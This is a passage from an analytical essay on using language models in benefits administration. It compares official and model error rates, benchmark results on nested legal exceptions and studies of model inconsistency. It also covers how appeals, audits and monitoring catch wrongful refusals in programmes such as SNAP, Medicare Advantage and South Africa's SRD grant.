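*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites human error rates of 20% to 40% in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system and 44% among refusals of SNAP food aid. Injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal as of 2017, and an estimated 7% died while waiting.

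Both error rates have caveats. The workers' compensation figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in a report that Magesh and colleagues date to 2008. The SNAP figure also counts failures to give proper notice, so some of those households may have been ineligible and counted only because their letter was defective.

Outcomes can also depend on which official decides the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. If those two judges saw similar cases, their error rates add up to at least 83 percentage points, whatever the correct grant rate was, so at least one of them was wrong in more than 40% of cases. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013)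 estimated that about 23% of applicants for American disability insurance would succeed with some initial examiners and fail with others.

People can also do badly on extreme cases. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein discusses work by Kleinberg and colleagues on American bail decisions. Judges did poorly with the highest-risk defendants, which Sunstein attributes to "Current Offense Bias", or giving too much weight to the present charge. If the strictest judges had been strict only with the riskiest defendants, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

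Those defendants were extreme but not unfamiliar, since the algorithm had plenty of past cases like theirs to learn from. The benefit and asylum figures are strong evidence that officials are a poor standard of accuracy in general. But because the figures don't separate unusual claims from ordinary ones, they don't show whether officials do better or worse than usual on claims that are hard for software.

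### Exceptions to exceptions

Models have a weakness of their own with rules of the form "A unless B, unless C". *Confidently Wrong*, a July 2026 benchmark from the rule-engine company Aethis, tested eight language models on 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concerned two requirements for British citizenship, 68 an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 an invented insurance policy for building projects. Not every model was tested on every part. Each model received the full rules and the facts of the case in labelled fields.

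The strongest models tested in March got all the citizenship scenarios right. The spacecraft law was harder. It requires crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, but exempts people aged 60 or over, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. In one line, a person passes if they have

(500 hours AND a licence) OR (age 60+ AND not orbital) OR 1,000 hours

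All three applicants in the table below should pass. The figures are the number of right answers in three tries.

| Applicant | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital mission | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The 59-year-old qualifies through flight hours alone, but both Claude models seem to have treated that route as if it depended on age. The 60-year-old meets the ordinary requirement and doesn't need an exemption. Opus may have stopped after noticing that the orbital mission cancelled the age exemption. An official would make the same mistake by refusing a carer's claim because one exemption didn't apply, without checking the others.

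Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right in March, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. When the researchers ran those seven scenarios ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs would not have corrected any of these errors, and an agency could have mistaken the agreement between runs for a sign that the answers were right.

To address the problem, the researchers wrote a new instruction telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions.

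| Claude Opus 4.6 | Right, out of 68 | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 61 | 7 | 0 |
| Corrective instruction | 44 | 4 | 20 |

The model now applied exemptions too freely, passing people with 499 hours and people with expired medical certificates. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, but whether that made the system worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval, as in the earlier examples, the total harm falls from 70 to 60. The two instructions do equal harm when a wrongful refusal is about 6.7 times as bad.

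That calculation applies only to this mix of scenarios, many of which the researchers designed to be difficult. In a real caseload, the new instruction might lead to the approval of many ineligible people for every eligible person it saved from a wrongful denial. The researchers also tried only one corrective instruction in this test, so a better one may exist. GPT-5.4, which had made no errors on the spacecraft law, made one with the new wording.

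### The same name, a different result

In April the researchers repeated the test with the original instruction. Opus 4.6 improved to 67 of 68 correct, although no new version had been announced, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On the insurance policy, GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 scenarios in March and none of an expanded set of 74 in April.

*Confidently Wrong* attributes this to silent changes in the models. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus's improvement, which came after 70 failures in a row. Silent changes are plausible, but the test software could also be responsible. The researchers had already corrected one result because their software cut off some of a model's answers, and withdrawn another because they couldn't reproduce it.

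An agency that buys access to a model over the internet can't assume that test results from March still hold in April, because the supplier may have changed the model. A new version that does better on average can still do worse for a particular group, since it may improve on six kinds of case and get worse on two others. Caputo proposes that the law should specify when changing a model counts as amending the rule it applies, so that the agency has to go through a formal process first. But an agency can comply with such a law only if it knows that the model has changed. A supplier could promise to keep a version fixed, or the agency could run an open model on its own computers and replace it only when it chooses to.

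### How much to trust the benchmark

*Confidently Wrong* comes entirely from researchers affiliated with Aethis, whose rule engine competes with the language models they tested. The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but this shows little because its own encoded rules served as the answer key. The researchers also added some of the hardest spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. No officials took the test, so the results can't show whether they would have handled the 59-year-old any better.

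The researchers also published results that weaken their case. By April, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 all solved every insurance scenario. The researchers then wrote 20 harder ones. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and GPT-5.4 got 19, or all 20 when set to reason before answering. Most of the setups failed on the same claim, this time by wrongly approving it.

The researchers also tested the models on 949 cases that outsiders had written, from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection. Opus 4.7 was right on 92.6% of them, and the engine, which relied on a language model to extract the facts, was right on 94.8%. On the six tasks the researchers picked at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

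The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered much more than the choice of system. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a contract clause stops a party from suing. When the prompt included worked examples, it answered "yes" almost every time and was right on 54% of the cases. Without the examples, it was right on 93%. An agency could easily cause a similar failure while trying to improve the model's answers.

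The same models do worse in outside tests on messier material. In Chatrath and colleagues' medical audits, GPT-5.4 was right only 72.8% of the time, although it made no errors on the spacecraft law. The tasks differ in several ways, but one important difference is that the audits required the system to find the facts in a patient's file, while the Aethis benchmark supplied them in labelled fields. For strong models, working out what happened to the claimant may now be harder than following a chain of exceptions. Stronger models have since replaced all those tested in the benchmark and may well solve every scenario in it.

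### Right once or right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time, and a single accuracy figure doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose a model is right on 97% of questions on a single try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly on all five of five tries. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly all five times.

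A claimant usually gets one decision, so the 97% is the better estimate of that person's chance of a correct answer. The 86% matters for equal treatment because it is the chance that five people with the same claim would all get the right answer. Errors that appear in some runs but not others also weaken the argument from noise. Sunstein was writing about statistical predictors, which always give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may give different outputs.

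A model's answer may also depend on details irrelevant to eligibility. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a final question, such as whether someone with stated circumstances qualified for an American benefit. The right answer didn't depend on who had written the conversation, yet the answers of two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, varied with the writer's gender and ethnicity. In some of the five subject areas, the answers differed between groups on more than half of the questions.

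These differences can be statistically clear but small. Averaged over all questions in a subject, the shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The earlier conversations also differed in topic, so the models may have reacted to what people discussed as well as how they wrote. Still, claimants with unusual circumstances often have to explain them in free text, which gives irrelevant cues more chances to influence the result.

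### Who needs housing most

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models would rank homeless households in St. Louis for scarce housing. It uses real questionnaires from 2021 to 2024, with questions about where people slept and how often they had been to hospital.

The researchers had a model judge which household was more in need in about 40% of all possible pairs. They combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the procedure. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

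| Households | Number | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household's place in the queue would therefore have depended largely on which run the agency used. The rankings also barely correlated with the two scoring systems that St. Louis uses (between −0.20 and 0.22).

Pokharel and colleagues found little consistency in how particular answers influenced the rankings. Living in a car slightly raised a single adult's position in one run with Llama 3 and slightly lowered it in the other. In a single ranking of families, "couch-hopping" had a very large effect and "couch-surfing" almost none, though they mean the same thing. Perhaps only one or two families wrote "couch-hopping", which would make the estimate unreliable, but an unusual claimant might well use a rare phrase.

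The models were very small, because the researchers wouldn't send confidential records to an outside company. In a separate test with ten published pairs of households, larger models including GPT-4 mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a given pair. Much of the inconsistency in the rankings may therefore come from using such small models.

The official scores aren't a reliable benchmark either, since critics accuse the main one of bias and of oversimplifying people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues also checked which rankings predicted who received intensive housing help. For single adults, the main official score had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the models. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than guessing. Caseworkers may have known things that the questionnaires left out, or may have given people whatever housing was available at the time.

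### Colorado's unemployment claims

The closest comparison of officials and a model on the same real claims comes from Colorado. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state's labour department on one stage of unemployment claims, the follow-up questions that adjudicators send when a worker and an employer give different accounts. Good questions can reveal the fact that makes a claim unusual. For example, if a worker mentions unsafe staffing as a reason for quitting, the adjudicator has to find out whether the danger was serious enough to count.

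The researchers trained two small models on past claims. One suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift, and the other turned the chosen topics into questions. Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims in which the employee had quit. Each alternated between weeks with and without the tool, and together they produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

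| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against the questions originally sent | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Unaided adjudicator in the trial against the questions originally sent | 56% | 26% | 105 |

The model beat the original questions by a wide margin, though with only 90 comparisons a gap that large could be chance (p = 0.1). Adjudicators working without the tool also beat the original questions, and by slightly more. Magesh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the eight adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, and they knew that researchers were watching.

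When the reviewers compared the model's drafts directly with those of unaided adjudicators, they preferred the adjudicators' drafts. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. A better interpretation is that the model may write better decisions than a busy office sends out, but it did worse than the same kind of official with time to think.

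Giving adjudicators the tool did not measurably change average quality (p = 0.37). It saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators finished some quick claims faster, but on complex claims, editing the model's questions took up the time it had saved. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, so an agency relying on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

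Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, but they almost never discarded it. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, so the editing was worthwhile. Two adjudicators had said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred their drafts when they used it. Such help would reduce the differences between adjudicators, but a result from two people is only suggestive.

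This test assessed questions rather than decisions, and nobody measured whether better questions led to fewer wrongful refusals. The model had only 8 billion parameters because claimants' records couldn't leave the state's secure computers. St. Louis had a similar constraint. The scores of the strongest commercial models are therefore a poor guide to the performance an agency with such a rule can expect, although the open models it could run have also improved.

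### The missing comparison

The case for language models is probably strongest when the law already provides for the unusual facts and the file contains them. A model can read every exemption in a long statute, and by April 2026 the best models made almost no mistakes on nested exceptions. Officials may not know all the exemptions. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

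Officials have a clearer advantage when the decisive fact is missing, if they have time to ask for it. A model could also send questions, and its questions in Colorado were fairly good, but someone still has to judge the reply and perhaps phone a hospital or an employer. When the law is unclear, comparing accuracy may not settle who should decide, because an official has legal authority to choose between two defensible readings and a model doesn't.

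This division is a reasonable guess rather than an experimental result. None of the studies described here had working officials and a current model decide the same unusual claims and then checked both against reliable answers. The New York benefits test by Toles and colleagues comes closest for eligibility decisions, but it compared the model with a researcher rather than a caseworker, and it used GPT-4o, an older model.

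A proper comparison would use claims that are unusual for different reasons. Officials with normal caseloads, officials with an hour per claim, and an AI system that could question the claimant would each decide every claim. Specialists who had not seen these decisions would determine the right answers, partly by making their own enquiries. The researchers would count wrongful refusals separately. They would also run the system several times on each claim and count failures that occurred in only some runs.

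The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) reports Sunstein's view that algorithms are especially useful where people are more likely to err and the algorithm is less likely to. This trial would identify those claims, but it would have to be fairly large. Suppose the system alone is right on 20% of the claims and the official alone is right on 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point lead, the researchers would need about 1,100 unusual claims. If one claim in 100 is unusual, they would have to search about 110,000 to find them, which a national benefits agency could do from its existing files.

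## Do appeals, audits and monitoring find the errors that remain?

Some wrong decisions will get past both the system and the reviewer, however an agency divides the work between them. These errors may still be found if the claimant appeals, an auditor happens to check the file, or somebody notices a pattern across many decisions.

### Who appeals

To appeal, a claimant has to understand from the notice that the decision may be wrong, have the time and help to challenge it, and think they might win. The warehouse worker who left to care for their father might read that people who resign can't get benefits, and accept this because they did resign. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of fraud in Michigan, told States Newsroom that people on benefits have the least access to legal help. Some have no computer or can't meet a short deadline.

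Delay also discourages people from appealing. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most claimants in the US Social Security Administration's disability programme between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year for an appeal to be resolved, and that nearly 110,000 died before they got a final decision. Many applicants were seriously ill, so the delay didn't necessarily cause those deaths, but any money came too late for the people who died.

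The people who appeal are therefore a selected sample of those refused, and the share who win can mislead. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of correctly refused people who appeal. If the tribunal always reaches the right answer,

reversal rate = (w × a) / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Here are two invented offices that each refuse 1,000 claims.

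| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 20 (20%) | 25 (5%) |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 9 (1%) | 25 (5%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 69% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 80 | 475 |

Office A loses a larger share of its appeals, although it makes a fifth as many mistakes, because its claimants are better at judging whether they have a case.

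### Reversals in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people in Medicare, the American health programme for older and disabled people. The insurers often require approval before treatment. They use AI to review some requests, but the published figures don't separate those from requests that staff handled alone.

The most complete recent data are for 2024 and come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

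| Stage | Requests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed, so it can't be applied to all refusals. The 380,000 reversals are about 9% of all refusals, which would be the insurers' error rate if they made no other mistakes. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the rate would be about 98%. Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum, because KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked a required document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had.

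A random sample gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong. The health department's inspector general took one from refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests for coverage met Medicare's rules (American Hospital Association, 2022). Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals overturned about 6% of all refusals. Even if all the overturned refusals were wrong, appeals corrected only about half of the wrongful refusals. The comparison is rough because the appeal figures cover all insurers, not just the 15, but appeals seem unlikely to have found most of the errors.

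A very high reversal rate can still be a useful warning. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that patients appealed, and the inspector general was concerned about those that nobody appealed, according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. One contractor, NaviHealth, handled half of these requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and 97% of its appealed refusals were overturned, according to ASHE, a society for hospital engineers. These figures suggest that NaviHealth refused too readily, although its requests may have differed from the others.

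KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% may not reflect a real change. The rates were lower in Medicaid plans run by insurers (47%) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%).

Differences in the appeals process may explain part of the gap. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that this automatic review makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. A reversal rate therefore depends on who decides the appeal and who reviews that decision, as well as on how many refusals were wrong.

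As for why so few people appeal, KFF suggests that patients may not know they can, or may find the process intimidating.

### An appeal that excluded new evidence

An appeal can correct a missing fact only if the claimant is allowed to supply it. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to adults with almost no income. Software checks each applicant against government databases and data from the banks. Anyone who received more than 624 rand that month fails the bank check. But the money could be a loan or belong to someone else, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains.

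Suppose a woman's sister sent her 700 rand to buy school shoes for a nephew. The check of her bank account would count it as income, and the agency would refuse her the grant. She could appeal online, but the regulations barred evidence she hadn't submitted with her application, and the application form had no place to upload any. Whoever decided her appeal would therefore see the 700 rand but not what it was for.

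In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled on a challenge by a think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants. According to the judgment (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*), the Treasury had defended the bank check partly by arguing that appeals could remedy mistakes. The government conceded at the hearing that these appeals were too narrow. The judge found the ban on new evidence unconstitutional and deleted the word "not" from the rule that an applicant "may not" submit it. He also struck down the rules that allowed the database and bank checks.

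*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners argued before that court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. The 33% figure is uncertain. The campaigners had given the High Court a similar estimate, 35%, which was inferred from the age of the unemployment records and how often people change jobs, without anyone checking individual refusals. The 99% failure rate may not show that the first decisions were sound, because if appeals can't consider new facts, most will fail however many of those decisions were wrong.

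The ruling isn't final. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026 but had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the SRD grant.

American disability claimants can submit new evidence when they first ask for reconsideration, and again at a hearing, where a judge decides the claim afresh. That would give the woman with the shoe money a fair chance. But these appeals usually took more than a year, which is too long for someone who needs the money to buy food. Judge Twala similarly said that in South Africa even a broader appeal would leave an applicant waiting too long.

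### How many of the 5,000 errors survive

In the example of a million claims, the system wrongly decided 5,000 unusual ones. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of these errors, 10% of the people still affected appeal, and 80% of them win. These rates are illustrative, although the last two are close to those in Medicare Advantage.

| Stage | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides | | 5,000 |
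| Reviewers catch 30% | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 10% appeal and 80% of them win | 280 | 3,220 |

The agency would win praise for a tribunal that corrects four in five of the mistakes it sees, even though 64% of the original errors would remain. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the calculation treats all 5,000 errors as wrongful refusals, and people who receive money by mistake seldom appeal.

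A better tribunal would hardly help, because 3,150 errors would remain even if all 350 appeals succeeded. Doubling the share of people who appeal would leave 2,940 errors. Doubling the share of errors that reviewers catch would leave 1,840, which is a good reason to fund review before appeals.

An agency can find more errors if it uses each successful appeal to look for similar ones. An official who learns from an appeal that the form has no box for caring responsibilities can search for other people who resigned and were refused. If the agency found four more errors of the same kind through each of the 280 successful appeals, 2,100 errors would remain.

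### How many files an auditor needs

An audit of randomly chosen decisions doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it will include few unusual claims.

If 1% of claims are unusual, the chance that a sample of n files includes at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of claims are unusual, an auditor needs to draw 299 random files to have a 95% chance of including at least one unusual claim. But the auditor can learn almost nothing from one file about how the system treats such claims. Estimating the error rate among unusual claims to within about 10 percentage points takes around 96 of them, which means drawing about 9,600 random files. At an hour per file, reviewing them would occupy nearly six officials for a year.

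If the agency had a list of the unusual claims, sampling from it would cut this to 96 hours. Without a list, the agency can still reduce the hours by using signs that a claim may be unusual, such as a rare diagnosis, a handwritten letter or a high novelty score. If these signs flag 50,000 of the million claims, including 6,000 of the 10,000 unusual ones, then 12% of the flagged claims are unusual. The auditor can then find 96 unusual claims by checking about 800 flagged files.

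The other 4,000 unusual claims are not flagged, so the auditor still has to check some unflagged claims. The table is calculated for 500 files from each group, using the error rates from the original example.

| | Claims | Files checked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 500 | 39 | 7.8% |
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 500 | 11 | 2.2% |

Simply adding the two groups together would give an error rate of 5%, twice the true one, because the auditor deliberately looked at too many flagged claims. Weighting each group by its size corrects this:

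0.05 × 7.8% + 0.95 × 2.2% ≈ 2.5%

The auditor learns the overall rate and that something is wrong with the flagged claims, which a purely random sample of 1,000 files would probably not have shown.

All of this assumes that the auditor can find the right answer. If an auditor only rereads the file, the family that came home by ferry still looks as though it never returned, and the auditor will record the decision as correct. So an agency should also contact some of the people it refused, above all those who didn't appeal. If it phoned 400 randomly chosen people who hadn't appealed and found that 40 had been entitled to the money, it could estimate that about 10% of unappealed refusals were wrong, give or take 3 points. A survey like this would take a few weeks and would fill much of the gap in the Medicare Advantage data.

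### Errors that the official measure omits

An audit can also be accurate but leave out some errors. Under a federal law, American states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP food aid based on their payment error rate, which measures how accurately they decide eligibility and amounts for households in the programme. The rate doesn't count households that a state wrongly rejects, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by States Newsroom.

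Suppose 1,000 households apply, and 100 of them have documents that don't quite match. Of those 100, 60 are eligible, as are all of the other 900. If the state pays everyone, it makes 40 wrong payments. If it refuses the 100, it makes no wrong payments but wrongly refuses 60 households. Its measured error rate, which counts only wrong payments, falls from 4% to zero, while its total mistakes rise from 40 to 60. Households with unusual circumstances seem especially likely to have documents that don't match, so they would bear many of the wrongful refusals.

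Reviewers found fault with nearly half of the SNAP denials in 2022. But the financial penalty for states depends on the payment error rate, so they are likely to buy software that lowers it. By November 2026 they were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find likely payment errors, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

Michigan, whose earlier unemployment system made thousands of false fraud findings, is one of these states. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of its health department, told state senators that an AI "case reading tool" was helping staff go through SNAP cases line by line. Staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, but Knezek said the tool would let the department scan every case "before that money goes out the door" and focus on those most likely to contain a payment error. A department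 spokesperson said the tool uses Google's Vertex AI and that eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions.

Checking every case could help unusual claimants, since a tool that reads the whole file might find an allowance that a caseworker missed. But Knezek described a check on outgoing payments, which would miss refused households because they receive no payment. Michigan could test whether the tool catches such mistakes by running it on a sample of refusals and having specialists check the results. Knezek also said the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", although the payment error rate doesn't measure fraud.

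The model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing on live Universal Credit claims in November 2026 also picks cases for staff to check. It could do much better than random selection and still miss most errors. Suppose it picks 10,000 claims out of 1 million, and staff find errors in 2,000 of them (20%). Staff also check 1,000 of the remaining claims at random and find errors in 60 (6%). The model would then find errors at more than three times the rate of random selection, but about 59,400 of the claims it didn't pick would also contain errors, or 97% of all claims with errors.

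The random group is also useful for retraining the model. If the department retrains it only on claims the model selected, the training data will contain few examples of the errors the model overlooks, and the same kinds of claim may escape review every year. If staff review only claims already in payment, they could find people who get too little, but not people who were wrongly turned away.

### Watching for patterns

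An error that looks isolated can turn out to be part of a pattern when someone reviews many cases together. The US Social Security Administration has gone further than most agencies in looking for such patterns. Glaze and colleagues describe the agency's Insight tool, which lets staff check a draft disability decision for roughly 30 quality issues. Insight grew out of years of work on the agency's records. The office that handles final appeals had replaced its analysts' free-form notes with a structured questionnaire, based on a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, which gave it data on why cases went wrong.

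The office used the data to make colour-coded tables showing which errors were common in which places. When it saw a problem, it reviewed a group of decisions closely and trained the judges concerned. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that skipped some of the required steps and usually gave an acceptable result anyway. Such shortcuts presumably fail most often in unusual claims, because the skipped step would have mattered there. Other errors arose because the guidance was unclear, and the office made hundreds of changes to its manual.

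Appeals are probably most useful for clarifying the manual, since a clearer manual also helps people who never appeal. But the data came largely from cases that appeal bodies had sent back, so an error that nobody challenges could go unnoticed. The number of cases sent back also depends on how strict the reviewers are. And a draft can pass all 30 checks and still be wrong because a hospital never sent the claimant's records.

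Monitoring can pick up some faults without waiting for appeals. Law professor Michele Gilman, quoted by States Newsroom, points to the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which emphasises involving people at every phase of an AI system's life. How well this works depends largely on whether those people look at the right groups. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year, or about 19,200 a week, and normally refuses 10%. If a software update causes it to refuse an extra 100 self-employed people in one week, its overall refusal rate rises only to about 10.5%, so staff could miss the fault unless they track self-employed claimants separately.

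| | Claims that week | Normal refusal rate | After the update | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 19,200 | 10% | 10.5% | 0.2 points |
| Self-employed | 200 | 10% | 60% | 2.1 points |

A manager who watches only the overall refusal rate might dismiss the change as noise or a slightly different mix of claims, but it would be immediately obvious in the rate for the self-employed. The agency should break down its refusals by as many characteristics as it can. With hundreds of small groups, though, some rates will jump by chance every week, and staff will need time to investigate them.

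Monitoring refusal rates works only for faults that start suddenly and affect a group the agency already records. A rule that has always refused people with two part-time jobs causes no jump in the refusal rate. To find faults like this, the agency has to compare the system's inputs with another source. In Allegheny County, checking a few dozen risk scores against the family histories every month would probably have exposed the faulty scores much sooner.
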